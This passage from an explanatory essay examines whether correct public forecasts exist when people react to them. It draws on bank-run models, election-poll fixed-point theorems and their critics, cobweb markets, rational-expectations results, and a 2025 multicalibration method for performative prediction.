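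These remedies have drawbacks. When the number of people who need money early is uncertain, a bank that stops paying may turn some of them away. Deposit insurance avoids this, but Diamond and Dybvig acknowledge that it can affect how much risk bank managers take, and expect it to need some regulation alongside it.

### Three correct probabilities

Forecasters often publish the probability of a bank run instead of the number of withdrawals. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI system publishes a probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers use this to decide whether to withdraw, and the probability of a run becomes

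f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The published probability is correct if the part after the first p is zero, so the correct forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. (Oesterheld and colleagues call the function monotonic, meaning that it never turns down as p rises. In fact it falls very slightly for forecasts below about 0.7%, but this doesn't matter here.)

| Published probability of a run | Probability that follows |
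|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5% |
| **10%** | **10%** |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 55% | 53.8% |
| **60%** | **60%** |
| 65% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 77.2% |
| **90%** | **90%** |
| 95% | 92.8% |

The middle forecast is unstable because the slope of f is greater than 1 there. The slope is 1.225 at 60%, compared with 0.4 at 10% and 0.64 at 90%. If the newspaper starts at 55% and keeps replacing its forecast with the probability that follows, the forecast drifts down to 10%. If it starts at 65%, the forecast drifts up to 90%.

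But an unstable forecast isn't necessarily hard to get right if the newspaper publishes only once. If it publishes a figure 1 point too high, it misses by about 0.6 points near 10%, 0.4 near 90% and only 0.2 near 60%. The miss depends on how far the slope is from 1, and the slope is closest to 1 at 60%. The error near 60% grows only if the newspaper keeps revising its forecast.

The table also shows that any forecast between 10% and 90% is wrong by at most 5.4 percentage points. A run either happens or doesn't, so an auditor would need to see a few hundred similar banks to detect an error of that size. A newspaper could therefore publish almost any probability in this range and appear accurate, while the risk of a run varied from 10% to 90% depending on which it published.

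### What do depositors do in the laboratory?

Laboratory evidence suggests that runs can start without any bad news about the bank. In *Experimental Evidence of Bank Runs as Pure Coordination Failures*, Arifovic, Jiang and Xu (2011) varied how many of the people who could wait had to wait to make it pay better than withdrawing. In the bank with $1.20 loans, for example, 60 of the 100 have to wait before waiting pays as well as withdrawing. Groups stayed close to the outcome without a run, or moved towards it, when few people had to wait, and ended up in a run when many had to. In a range between these levels, neither pattern held.

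Two forecasts can both be correct if published, even if one outcome is more likely than the other when no forecast is published. Someone who knew how much coordination a bank required from its depositors could often make a good private forecast. A public forecaster would still have to decide what to publish, since depositors who would have waited might run if they were told that everyone else would.

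Depositors may also run when the theory gives them no reason to. In *Panic bank runs*, Kiss, Rodriguez-Lara and Rosa-García (2018) found that people who saw others withdraw often withdrew too, even when neither the bank's condition nor a lack of coordination gave them a reason to. The participants overestimated the probability that a run was under way, and how much a person disliked losses helped predict whether they would panic. If real depositors behave like this, a calculation based only on their financial interests will underestimate how strongly they react to signs of a run, and could find one correct forecast where there are several.

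The same researchers later let depositors move their money to a priority account and found that this reduced both panics and runs caused by a failure to coordinate (Rodriguez-Lara, Kiss and Rosa-Garcia, 2022).

### Can private information leave only one outcome?

Some economists think that models produce two outcomes because of an unrealistic assumption. Morris and Shin (2001), in *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling*, object that people are not certain what others will do. If each depositor relies on their own slightly inaccurate information, depositors' beliefs about each other can lead to a single outcome. That outcome depends on the bank's condition and on everybody knowing that the others are rational. Economists call such models *global games*.

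Suppose that nobody knows exactly what the bank's loans will be worth if it holds them, and that each of the 100 depositors has a private estimate that is slightly off.

1. If the loans will be worth less than $1 for each dollar lent, withdrawing is better whatever other people do.
2. A depositor whose estimate is just above $1 knows that many others may have estimates below it and will certainly withdraw. This makes waiting a bad bet for him, so he withdraws too.
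3. A depositor with a slightly higher estimate can predict this and withdraws as well, and the same reasoning spreads to higher and higher estimates.
4. Suppose also that above some very high value waiting is always better, perhaps because another bank would step in to help. Then confidence spreads downwards from there in the same way.
5. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single cutoff. Depositors with estimates below it withdraw, and those with estimates above it wait.

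We can calculate the cutoff if the errors in the estimates are very small. A depositor whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff expects to do equally well by withdrawing or waiting. He doesn't know whether most other people's estimates are higher or lower than his, so he treats every number of withdrawals from 0 to 100 as equally likely. On average, withdrawing then pays him about 97.9 cents, and waiting pays about 59.8 cents for every dollar that a loan will be worth. The two are equal if each loan will be worth about $1.64, so that is the cutoff.

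If the loans will be worth $2, nobody runs. If they will be worth $1.20, as in the original example, everybody runs, even though they would all have been better off waiting. So when there is only one outcome, it may well be the bad one.

This argument is a good reply to the claim that a bank's fate is a matter of chance, and it fits the laboratory finding that runs depend on how much coordination a bank requires. It is less convincing once somebody publishes a forecast, because it assumes that depositors are unsure what others will do, and a forecast that everybody sees and believes removes that uncertainty. If all 100 depositors believe that nobody will withdraw, each expects about $1.20 for waiting, and nobody withdraws. A published forecast of 0 withdrawals is therefore correct. A published forecast of 100 would also be correct, although only 100 would have been correct as a private forecast.

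Morris and Shin conclude that public information has a disproportionate influence on the outcome compared with private information. Real depositors would probably combine the forecast with what they already knew. If they gave it little weight, there might still be only one correct forecast, so a forecaster is more likely to have several correct forecasts to choose from if people trust him.

### Accuracy doesn't settle which forecast to publish

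Forecasts are *calibrated* if each one matches the average outcome on the occasions when it is given. Suppose 100 towns each have a newspaper and a bank like the one Oesterheld and colleagues describe. If every newspaper publishes a 10% probability of a run, about 10 of the banks will suffer one, and if every newspaper publishes 90%, about 90 will. Both sets of forecasts are calibrated, but the second leads to about 80 more runs.

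A forecaster who wants only to be calibrated therefore has no reason to choose 10% over 90% or 60%. (An AI system that earns a score for each forecast might still have a reason, because some fixed points can earn a higher score than others.) To choose well, the forecaster also has to consider how the forecast will affect people. Oesterheld and colleagues would ideally want very capable AI forecasters not to think about how to influence the world at all. Failing that, they would want these systems to choose good fixed points over bad ones, if good ones exist.

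Forecasters may be reluctant to decide which outcomes are good. They could instead publish whichever correct forecast is closest to what would have happened without one. This works well for Merton's bank, where the forecaster would publish that the bank will survive. But if the loans are worth $1.20 and depositors have only their private estimates, a run would happen without a forecast. The rule would then have the forecaster publish that all 100 will withdraw, and the depositors would get $80 between them. A forecast that nobody will withdraw would be just as accurate if the depositors believed it, and they would get $120.

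## Do the objections to the proofs succeed?

The 1954 proofs show that a correct public forecast exists if the reaction function R is continuous and bounded. Critics have mostly attacked the continuity condition or doubted that we can learn anything about elections from a theorem. There were two correct forecasts for the bank with $1.20 loans even though its R jumped, so the objections matter only if they show that a forecaster would be wrong, and by how much.

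### Votes come in whole numbers

In 1982 one issue of the philosophy journal *Inquiry* carried two articles criticizing Simon's election paper, followed by a reply from Simon. One critic, the Norwegian mathematician Karl Egil Aubert, objected that Simon had no right to use continuous variables. Among 1,000 voters, A can get 520 votes or 521 but nothing in between, so his share cannot change continuously with the forecast.

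The cosmologist John Barrow repeated the objection in his book *Impossibility*. The economist Steven Durlauf replied in a review that it "completely misses the point" about self-consistent prediction. Barrow (1998) insisted in *In short*, a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

Barrow is right that the theorem doesn't apply as stated, but this makes almost no difference to a pollster. Let T be the true reaction function, which changes in steps. Suppose T always stays within a small amount δ of a continuous function C, whose values also lie between 0 and 100.

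1. Since C is continuous and bounded, it has a fixed point P, so C(P) = P.
2. If the pollster publishes this P, A gets T(P).
3. T(P) differs from C(P) by at most δ, and C(P) equals P.
4. So the forecast misses by at most δ.

The size of δ depends on how many voters change their minds at the same published figure. If they switch one at a time as the figure rises, each step in T is one vote high, and a continuous line through the middle of every step is never more than half a vote from T. With a million voters, half a vote is 0.00005 percentage points. If 1,000 of the million switch at the same figure, that step is 0.1 points high, and the pollster can still publish a figure that misses by at most 0.05 points, which is far less than his sampling error.

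Rounding the forecast is a bigger problem than the fact that votes come in whole numbers. In the example of a strong underdog effect, the correct forecast was 50.8 percent. A newspaper that prints only whole percentages would print 51, and A would get 50.5 percent.

If voters react only in the direction of the forecast, a forecast can even be exactly right in whole votes. Start with a forecast of no votes for A, and replace it with the number of votes it would bring him. Keep doing this. A higher forecast never costs A any votes, so the numbers can only rise or stay the same, and they can't go above the size of the electorate. They must therefore stop at some number, and that number is a correct forecast. (This is a simple case of a theorem that the logician Alfred Tarski published in 1955. It doesn't need continuity.)

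In a small group, a single vote can change the result so much that no published forecast is correct. Suppose a committee has five members, two of whom always support A and two B. The fifth likes to surprise people, so he votes for A if the published forecast for A is below 50% and for B otherwise. His vote is a fifth of the total, so A gets 60% in the first case and 40% in the second, and any forecast misses by at least 10 points.

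### Can mathematics show what is possible in an election?

Aubert also objected that mathematics alone cannot establish facts, even facts about what is possible. This is true, but Simon proved only that if the result depends continuously on the forecast, then some forecast is correct. Only evidence about voters can show whether that condition holds for a given election.

The conditional result is enough to answer the sceptic's claim that a correct public forecast is impossible. A single case in which people react to a forecast and it is still correct refutes that claim, even if the election is hypothetical.

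The other critical article, *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), argues that Simon's proof depends mostly on assumptions about society rather than on mathematics. The argument has some merit, because writing R(P) assumes that the published number determines the result, given everything else about the election. But the same number might have a different effect if a rival pollster contradicts it, or if the losing candidate denounces it on television. A pollster who can't foresee such events doesn't know R. But he may not be able to make a good private forecast either, since a surprise on television can change votes even if he publishes nothing.

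The article also objects that Simon's approach makes people's reactions to social knowledge look like a strange irregularity, when they are a normal part of social life. That is a fair criticism of a social science that ignores such reactions, but it doesn't fit Simon's proof, which includes them in R from the start.

Aubert also thought the proof was redundant, because experience already shows that published election forecasts can come true. Experience does refute the most extreme sceptics, but those forecasts may have come true by luck or because hardly anybody reacted to them. Simon's theorem covers elections in which the reaction is strong enough to change the winner, and success in elections with weaker reactions is little evidence that a forecast can be correct in those cases.

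These objections reflected a general dislike of borrowed mathematics. *Karl Aubert on mathematical modelling* reproduces the introduction to a 1984 paper in which Aubert suggested that social scientists imitate physics partly out of an inferiority complex. He wrote that in many universities there was "no better way to impress or silence a colleague" than to cite a deep theorem. Simon is somewhat open to this charge, since he didn't need Brouwer's theorem to prove his result for a single percentage, but using a stronger theorem than necessary doesn't invalidate his proof. He evidently still thought the question was worth asking, since he returned to it in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).

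### What if the outcome really jumps?

Suppose candidate A gets 45% of the vote if the published forecast of A's share is above 50%, and 55% otherwise. A forecast of 50% then brings a result of 55%, and a forecast of 50.1% brings 45%. Every possible forecast misses by at least 5 points. The proof fails here because, as the forecast rises past 50%, the result minus the forecast jumps from 5 points to about −5 without ever being zero.

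The direction of the jump matters. If A instead gets 55% when the forecast is above 50 and 45% otherwise, then 45 and 55 are both correct. Only a jump away from the forecast can leave the forecaster with nothing correct to publish. (Even then, as Perdomo proves, a forecaster who chooses his figure at random can be right on average, as long as the outcomes are bounded.)

A large jump requires many people to change what they do at the same published figure. In an election, the most likely figure is 50%, because it separates winning from losing and newspapers change their headlines there. But voters differ in how they read a poll, and many of them know that 49.9% and 50.1% are practically the same result, so a drop of 10 points between those two figures seems unlikely.

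Jumps are much more plausible when an official rule or a single decision-maker responds to the forecast. Suppose a health ministry closes all schools if the published forecast for an epidemic is above 1,000 hospital patients. There will be 1,400 patients if the schools stay open and 600 if they close. A forecast of 1,200 closes the schools and is too high by 600, while a forecast of 900 leaves them open and is too low by 500. Every possible forecast is wrong by at least 400. Navigation software could cause a similar jump in delays if it sent every car down a side street once the predicted delay passed ten minutes.

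The ministry could solve the problem by changing its rule. Suppose it closes no schools at a forecast of 600, all of them at 1,400, and a proportionate share in between. If each open school adds the same number of patients, then at a forecast of 1,000 the ministry closes half the schools and there are 1,000 patients.

In practice, a very steep curve is nearly as bad as a jump. If A's vote falls smoothly from 55% to 45% as the forecast rises from 49.9 to 50.1, then 50 is a correct forecast, as the theorem implies. But if a pollster publishes 50.05, A gets 47.5%. No pollster knows R to a twentieth of a point, so the steepness of R matters more in practice than whether it is continuous.

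### What if the forecast changes the data behind it?

The onion forecaster knew his market from the start, but many forecasters have to learn about theirs from prices, which respond to forecasts. Jordan showed in 1980 that such a forecaster may have no statistically correct forecast to publish.

Radner (1979) explained in *Rational Expectations Equilibrium* that when traders have different information, prices may reveal to some of them what only others knew. Traders can infer this only if they have some idea of how prices depend on information. A forecaster can tell them, but if they act on what he says, prices may stop depending on information in the way he described.

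A hypothetical salt market shows how this can leave no correct forecast. Every autumn a town has 100 tonnes of salt to sell, and the coming winter is equally likely to be cold or mild. The roads department knows which it will be because it has a private weather service. At price p, the department wants to buy 80 − p tonnes before a cold winter and 60 − p tonnes before a mild one.

The fishermen use salt to preserve their catch, and they fish less in cold weather. They would want 60 − p tonnes of salt if they knew the winter would be cold, 80 − p if they knew it would be mild, and 70 − p if they thought the two equally likely. They have no weather service, so they rely on a public forecaster, who has to work out the chance of a cold winter from the price of salt.

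| What the forecaster publishes | Price before a cold winter | Price before a mild winter |
|---|---|---|
| A 50% chance of cold every autumn | 25 | 15 |
| The right winter every autumn | 20 | 20 |

If he publishes 50% every autumn, the price is 25 before cold winters and 15 before mild ones. Anyone who sees the price can then tell which winter is coming, so 50% is not the correct forecast for them. But if he uses the price to announce the right winter, the fishermen adjust their purchases and exactly cancel the change in the roads department's demand. The price is then 20 before both kinds of winter, so he can't tell them apart. No rule for turning the price into a forecast is statistically correct.

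Continuity fails in the step from prices to information, even though all the demand curves in this market are straight lines. If the price is even a penny higher before a cold winter than otherwise, a careful forecaster can identify the winter with certainty, but if the two prices are equal, he learns nothing from the price. The correct forecast therefore stays at certainty however small the difference becomes, then drops to 50% when the difference is zero.

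The forecaster can avoid the problem by ignoring the price. A forecast of 50% every autumn is right on average, since half the winters are cold, but it wastes the information in the price. *Admissible market data structures* (Jordan 1982) shows that if a trader does use market data that vary, he must see at least the price and his own trade to guarantee that correct expectations exist in general. The price alone is not enough, nor is the price together with the total volume of trade.

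The salt market fits this result. The total volume is 100 tonnes every year, so the fishermen can't learn anything about the winter from it, but they can learn from their own purchases. If they know whether the winter will be cold or mild, they buy 40 tonnes before a cold one and 60 before a mild one, at a price of 20 in both cases. Fishermen who see that they are buying 40 tonnes can therefore conclude that the winter will be cold, and 40 tonnes is what they want in that case. It is strange to learn about the weather from a purchase you are still deciding on, but the equilibrium requires only that beliefs and purchases be consistent with each other.

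This sort of failure depends on a coincidence in the salt market, because the fishermen's reaction has to cancel the roads department's exactly. If the fishermen wanted 62 − p tonnes before a cold winter instead of 60 − p, the price with everybody informed would be 21 before a cold winter and 20 before a mild one. The forecaster could then infer the winter from the price, and his forecast would be correct. Radner showed that in his model an equilibrium exists "generically", meaning in all but exceptional cases of this kind. In their survey of this research, *The Existence of Rational Expectations Equilibrium*, Allen and Jordan (1998) describe similar results for smooth economies that meet some further conditions on dimensions. Roughly, there must be enough prices to reveal everything that traders don't know.

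Prices that nearly coincide are still a practical problem. If they are 21 and 20, a forecaster who misreads the price by 1 predicts the wrong winter with complete confidence.

Jordan's *A dynamic model of expectations equilibrium* also avoids the problem, by having people learn from prices in earlier rounds of trading until prices reveal nothing new. This process reaches an equilibrium even when the data would otherwise be insufficient for one to exist. Suppose the fishermen buy some salt on Monday, before any forecast. The price is 25 or 15, and the forecaster uses it to announce the winter on Tuesday. Tuesday's price is then 20 whichever winter is coming, but this doesn't matter because the forecast can't change Monday's price.

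### What if people want the forecaster to be wrong?

Some people might react to a forecast purely to spite the forecaster. If the forecaster tells a contrary man that he will order tea, the man orders coffee. This defeats a forecast about one person's choice between two drinks as effectively as Holmes's change of station does. Barrow mentions general arguments by Popper and the scientist Donald MacKay against predictions that become part of what they predict. He wanted to explain why Simon's theorem seemed to contradict them. The tea example is consistent with Simon's theorem, because a forecast can be wrong about every member of a crowd who hears his own choice predicted and still be right about the crowd's average.

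The theorem still applies, and a correct forecast exists, if the number of voters who turn against A out of spite rises gradually with his published lead. These voters are then part of an underdog effect.

The spiteful voters can make every possible forecast wrong only if they act together. Suppose a group with 4% of the votes waits for the forecast, knows exactly how everyone else will vote, and then votes to make the forecast as wrong as possible. The other voters give A 50% of the total, so the group can put him anywhere from 50% to 54%. If the pollster publishes 51%, the group gives A all its votes and he gets 54%, so the forecast is off by 3 points. If the pollster publishes 52%, the group can make the forecast wrong by only 2 points.

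In general, the group can make the forecast miss by half the group's share of the vote, but no more if the pollster chooses the forecast well. This is still true if the other voters react to the forecast, provided they react continuously. For each forecast, take the midpoint of the range of results the group could bring about. This midpoint changes continuously with the forecast, so by the original proof some forecast equals its own midpoint.

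Defiance therefore works best when very few people determine the outcome. One spiteful voter in a million can throw a forecast off by half a vote, but the tea drinker's choice is the whole outcome being forecast. A large group could make a forecast badly wrong, but it would need excellent information and strict discipline, and its members would have to care more about embarrassing a pollster than about who wins.

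### Do the results hold only for people who avoid the crowd?

Palacio-Vera's claim that Grunberg and Modigliani's results need a significant proportion of "hermits", who avoid the crowd, would exclude most bank runs. The claim comes from a model with different assumptions. Forecasters in it don't know what people expect or how far they will believe an announcement, and people learn from their errors by the rule

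new expectation = old expectation + α × (outcome − old expectation),

where α is above 0 and at most 1. A small α means that people change their expectations slowly.

On the river road, where every driver is a hermit, 100 − Z drivers come if drivers expect Z. Suppose they expect 20, the traffic service publishes a forecast of 50, and they move halfway towards it, so that they expect 35. That evening 65 drivers come, so the forecast is wrong. If α is 0.25, drivers expect 42.5 the next evening and 57.5 come. The evening after that 53.75 come, and the number keeps falling towards 50. The service didn't need to know how far drivers would believe its forecast, because they learn from each evening's turnout and their expectations approach 50. If α is 1, they overcorrect every time, and the number who come alternates between 65 and 35 forever.

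This is a useful result about forecasts of where things will settle. But Grunberg and Modigliani asked whether a forecast can be right about the event it announces. For the first evening, the correct forecast was 60. Drivers who had expected 20 would have moved halfway to the forecast and expected 40, and 60 would have come. To find that figure, the service would have had to know how much drivers would trust its forecast, as Grunberg and Modigliani's proof assumes.

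Palacio-Vera's argument about "trackers", who follow the crowd, does not refute the theorem either. He concludes that if people only partly believe a forecast, and everyone is a tracker, no correct public forecast is possible. In his example, a forecaster publishes that 7/8 of people will cooperate, knowing that the true figure will be half of whatever he publishes. The forecast is wrong because only 7/16 cooperate. By the same rule, however, a forecast that nobody will cooperate would be correct. If the people are depositors and cooperating means leaving their money in the bank, this is a forecast of a complete run, which a forecaster would have good reasons not to publish.

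His objection about what forecasters can know is stronger. If trackers move partway from their own expectation to the published figure, the correct forecast is the figure they already expected. A forecaster who doesn't know that figure can't work out the correct forecast, and the figure may change suddenly.

Expectations may not settle as people learn, either. In Palacio-Vera's model, raising people's expectations by one point raises the outcome by at most one point. With the strong underdog effect, it lowers the outcome by 1.5 points. Each round of learning then multiplies the error by 1 − 2.5α, where α is the share of the gap between expectation and outcome that people correct each round. If α is above 0.8, the errors grow. Palacio-Vera acknowledges that his findings depend on assumptions such as linear behaviour and the absence of thresholds.

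Even when people settle down, a private forecast of the outcome is correct only under conditions he calls stringent. The equilibrium has to be unique and survive random disturbances, and people have to reach it before it moves. If roadworks change the routes every week, slow learners may never get there. He also reports that in 1964 the economist Kurt Rothschild extended Grunberg and Modigliani's market to many periods and found that the price never settled if the published forecasts were imperfect. People can recover from one bad forecast, but they may never settle if they get a new one every season.

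### Which objections succeed?

None of the objections refutes the theorems. The objection that votes are whole numbers comes closest formally, since it shows that Brouwer's theorem doesn't strictly apply to an election, but the resulting error is too small for any pollster to notice. Aubert is right that mathematics can't establish facts, but Simon's conclusion doesn't require mathematics to do that.

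The objections from real jumps and from Jordan's markets are more serious, because in both cases even a forecaster with perfect knowledge may have no correct forecast to publish. They limit the theorems mainly to large groups whose members don't all respond to the same trigger, and to forecasts based on data that don't change when people act on the forecast. Defiance adds a limit only when defiant people control a large share of the outcome. Palacio-Vera's model doesn't cast doubt on the existence of a correct forecast, but it gives good reasons to doubt that a forecaster who faces trackers could work it out.

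## Could a forecaster actually find the correct forecast?

A forecaster who knows the reaction function R can calculate a correct forecast, at least if he has to publish only one number. In the onion market, the price always lies between 0 and 50, so he first works out what price would follow a forecast of 25, the midpoint. If that price would be above 25, there is a correct forecast above 25, and if it would be below 25, there is one below. He then repeats the test at the middle of the remaining half. Ten steps narrow the range to less than 0.05, however curved R is, as long as it is continuous. This search doesn't work with several prices at once, because the gap between outcome and forecast can then point in any direction.

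Most forecasters don't know R. They can still publish a forecast, see what happens, and do better next time.

### Trial and error

The simplest method is to publish the last price as the next forecast. In the original onion market, where p = 45 − 0.5P, this method led from 33 towards 30, and the seventh published forecast misses by less than 0.1. The forecaster doesn't need a theory of the market or even need to know how far growers believe him. If they move only halfway towards his forecasts, the same method leads him to 31.2, the correct forecast in that case.

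Now suppose growers can expand more cheaply, and bring three extra tonnes instead of one for each unit of price they expect. The price is then p = 45 − 1.5P, so the correct forecast is 18. The forecaster starts close to it, at 20.

| Season | Forecast when p = 45 − 0.5P | Price | Forecast when p = 45 − 1.5P | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 28.5 | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 28.5 | 30.75 | 15 | 22.5 |
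| 3 | 30.75 | 29.6 | 22.5 | 11.25 |
| 4 | 29.6 | 30.2 | 11.25 | 28.1 |
| 5 | 30.2 | 29.9 | 28.1 | 2.8 |

In the steeper market, a forecast of 18 would be right, but the forecaster never reaches it because each miss is one and a half times as large as the last. The misses stop growing only because the price can't fall below zero. Eventually he alternates between forecasting 45, which brings in more onions than people would take even for free, and forecasting 0, which brings in so few that the price is 45.

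He can avoid this by correcting himself less. If he moves only halfway from his last forecast to the price that followed, his forecast goes from 20 to 17.5, then to 18.1 and 17.97. Any fraction below 80% works in this market, but a steeper market would need a smaller fraction, and he doesn't know how steep his market is. Using more past prices also helps. Dufresne and Vázquez-Abad, in *Cobweb Theorems with Production Lags and Price Forecasting*, show that prices are steadier when people base their forecasts on a longer period. In the steeper onion market, publishing the average of the last two prices makes the swings shrink. If he publishes the average of all past prices, each new price changes his forecast less than the one before, so his corrections eventually become small enough for any market of this kind. The effects of good and bad weather also average out.

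Smaller corrections don't help when R slopes upwards too steeply. In the example of the bank whose 100 depositors differ in how nervous they are, 40 withdrawals is a correct forecast, but a forecast of 41 leads to 42 withdrawals. A forecaster who publishes 41 and then moves halfway to the outcome arrives at 41.5, which is further from 40. Trial and error is also risky for a bank because a wrong forecast may cause it to fail.

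### Cobwebs

Onion growers can produce these zigzags without any forecaster, if they all expect last year's price to return. On a graph of supply and demand, the path of the price looks like a spider's web, so economists call this the *cobweb* model. *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations* (Poitras, 2023) traces the model to three economists who published it, apparently independently, in 1930. *The Cobweb Theorem* (Ezekiel, 1938) distinguished between swings that shrink, grow or stay the same size.

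One of the three, the Italian economist Umberto Ricci, used the model against the American Henry Moore, who had estimated supply and demand for potatoes and thought that the market would return to equilibrium after a disturbance. By Moore's figures, each swing in the price should be about 1.14 times as large as the one before. Ricci wrote that the American economy, at least in potatoes, was "at the mercy of the tragic fate of a growing disequilibrium". But as Poitras explains, Ricci also found that slightly different figures for supply would keep the swings the same size or make them die out. A forecaster who has estimated a slope close to −1 therefore can't be confident that publishing the last price will lead him to the correct forecast.

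In *Cobweb Cycles and Partially Correct Forecasting* (1964), Kurt Rothschild used a cobweb model to find that the price never settles if published forecasts are imperfect. According to Palacio-Vera, the price did approach equilibrium, in shrinking swings, if the forecasts were perfect and the market met certain stability conditions. A persistent error would prevent this. For example, an onion forecaster who publishes 31 every season gets a price of 29.5 every season, never 30. But if his errors shrink, as they do when he starts from 33 and keeps correcting himself, the price converges to 30.

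In 1963 the philosopher Roger Buck thought the 1954 theorem was about this kind of catching up. He thought a correct public forecast was possible if a series of failed forecasts, each adjusted for the reaction to the one before, converged to some value. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that he had misunderstood their theorem, though they called the mistake tempting. The steeper onion market shows why he was wrong, since 18 is a correct forecast there even though the series never converges. Buck's account works better as a description of how a forecaster who doesn't know R might find the number in markets where the series does converge.

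### What if the growers have already found it?

If growers already expected the correct price, a forecaster could ask them for it instead of running the trials, but his announcement would then tell them nothing new. Muth thought people in markets generally did expect the correct price, and he regarded the cobweb model as the main alternative to his theory.

Muth objected that growers in the cobweb model never learn. Whenever they expect a price above equilibrium they get one below it, and the reverse. The best evidence for the model was the regular cycle in the price of hogs and some other farm products, but Muth pointed out that the cycles were too long for the model. To fit Ezekiel's chart of cattle prices, cattle would have to take five to seven years to produce. Random shocks can also produce fairly regular cycles without any mistaken expectations. Muth admitted that shocks with lasting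 effects could make the comparison of cycle lengths misleading, so this evidence weakens the cobweb model but doesn't show that growers' expectations are rational.

He also showed that correcting a forecast partway can be exactly right. Suppose that permanent shocks that nobody can observe directly, such as new farming methods, affect supply. The rational forecast is then an average of past prices that gives recent prices more weight. This is the same as moving a fixed fraction of the way from the last forecast to the last price, and the right fraction depends on supply and demand. It is two thirds for the original onion market and two fifths for the steeper one. Two fifths is also the fraction that would have taken the forecaster from 20 to 18 in a single step. Growers who had picked up the right fraction by habit would therefore forecast as well as an economist who knew all the equations.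 Muth did not claim that businessmen's own calculations resemble the economist's.

But how would growers come to have the right habit? *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience* (1979) calls the literature "strangely vague" about this. Muth relied on competition to favour accurate expectations, but the paper argues that whether it can depends on how costly and difficult they are to form. This seems a serious gap in Muth's theory to me. If the forecaster finds the correct forecast by asking the growers, we still need to explain how the growers found it.

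A laboratory experiment suggests that people can learn to be roughly right on average, but don't fully find the correct forecast. In *Learning in Cobweb Experiments*, Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2007) asked participants to predict the next price in a market where the price depended on their predictions. Participants did not know the equations and could learn only from past prices and predictions. In the unstable versions of the market, the average price was close to the rational one, but prices varied significantly more than they would have with rational expectations. Hommes and colleagues found no pattern in these fluctuations that a participant could easily have exploited. A forecaster who knew the correct price and had the participants' trust could still have reduced the fluctuations.

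### A method that works for any reaction

Perdomo proved in 2025 that a forecaster who knows nothing about R can learn to make forecasts that are correct in a certain average sense. He assumes the forecaster has many similar cases to practise on, such as patients at risk of heart disease. Each case has features x, such as age and smoking history, which the forecast can't change. The forecaster publishes a number p between 0 and 1. The outcome y, also between 0 and 1, can depend on x and p in any way. For example, a high forecast may lead a doctor to prescribe treatment that prevents the disease.

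The forecasts count as correct if they pass a set of tests. A test is a function c(x, p) that gives more weight to some cases than to others, and the forecasts pass if

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every test c in the set,

where E is the average over cases and ε is a small allowance for error. If c is always 1, the average forecast has to match the average outcome. If c is 1 for smokers and 0 for everybody else, the forecasts have to be right on average for smokers. If c is large only when p is near 0.3, then outcomes have to average about 0.3 after forecasts near 0.3. Computer scientists call forecasts that pass many such tests at once *multicalibrated*.

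To find forecasts like this, Perdomo uses methods from a game called *online forecasting*. In each round, the forecaster publishes p, and an opponent who has seen p chooses the outcome. The opponent can make every forecast wrong, but can't keep making them wrong in the same direction if the forecaster plays well. A public that reacts to forecasts is never harder to forecast than this opponent, so a method that works in the game also works on the public.

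One suitable method, called K29, goes as follows.

1. For each forecast p he could publish, the forecaster adds up his past errors y − p, giving more weight to errors on similar cases with forecasts near p. Call the sum S(p).
2. If S(1) is zero or positive, outcomes have not been falling short even of his highest forecasts, so he publishes 1.
3. Otherwise, if S(0) is zero or negative, outcomes have not been exceeding even his lowest forecasts, so he publishes 0.
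4. Otherwise S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it is zero somewhere in between, and he publishes a p where it is zero.

The last step uses the intermediate value theorem, as the proof for one price did. But now S has to be continuous, while R can have jumps of any size. The forecaster constructs S from his own records and can make it continuous by choosing suitable weights. Earlier methods for learning forecasts of this kind generally required outcomes to respond smoothly to the forecast. This excluded cases like the schools Perdomo mentions, where counsellors give extra attention to pupils whose predicted chance of success is below a fixed threshold.

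Whatever the outcome, the new error can't add to a bias that similar forecasts already have. After n rounds, the total error for any one test is therefore at most roughly √n, so the average error is at most roughly 1/√n.

To turn this into a forecasting rule for new cases, the forecaster plays n rounds with real people and keeps the rule he used in each round. For each new case, he picks one of the n rules at random and publishes the forecast it gives. Chance variation in the n cases adds some error, but this error also shrinks as 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of cases halves the total error. For a single test, Perdomo's formula gives a cautious upper limit on the error, at 95% confidence, of about 8 percentage points after 10,000 cases and 0.8 points after a million.

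No method can improve on the 1/√n rate in general, even when nobody reacts to the forecasts, because the error in estimating how often a biased coin lands heads shrinks no faster than that. In this setting, therefore, learning to forecast people who react is not much harder than learning to forecast people who don't. This is good support for Grunberg and Modigliani's view that the main difficulties are those of private forecasting, and it doesn't require their assumption that the forecaster has a complete theory of how people will react.

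However, the result needs many cases. It can help a hospital that sees thousands of patients, but a pollster forecasting a presidential election held every four years would need four centuries to collect 100 cases. The result also assumes that forecasts don't change the features x. In the salt market, the forecaster's data were prices, which moved when people acted on what he said, so the problem Jordan discovered remains.

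### Right on average and never on the day

When R jumps, a method of this kind can pass its tests only by varying the forecast. In the earlier election, candidate A gets 45% if the published forecast is above 50%, and 55% otherwise, so no single forecast is correct. If the pollster tosses a coin to choose between publishing 49.9% and 50.1%, A gets 55% after the first forecast and 45% after the second. Over many such elections, the average forecast and the average result are both 50%, yet the pollster misses by 5.1 points every time. In a single election, he would do slightly better to publish 50% and miss by 5.

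Forecasts that are right on average can still be useful to somebody who cares only about a total. Suppose 100 towns each follow the health ministry's rule of closing schools when the forecast for an epidemic is above 1,000 patients. A forecaster publishes 1,000 in half the towns, where the schools stay open and there are 1,400 patients, and 1,001 in the other half, where the schools close and there are 600. A company that supplies medicine to all the towns can rely on the total, but each town's hospital has about 400 patients more or fewer than it prepared for.

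Anybody who looked at the exact figures would see the trick, because there are 1,400 patients every time the forecast is 1,000. These forecasts aren't calibrated in the ordinary sense. They pass Perdomo's tests because his guarantees cover tests that are continuous in p. A continuous test gives nearly the same weight to two forecasts that are very close together, so the errors above and below cancel. Ignoring such a small difference is odd here, because the ministry plans differently for 1,000 patients than for 1,001, and its decision is the reason the forecasts go wrong. It is usually sensible, since a difference of one patient wouldn't normally change anyone's plans.

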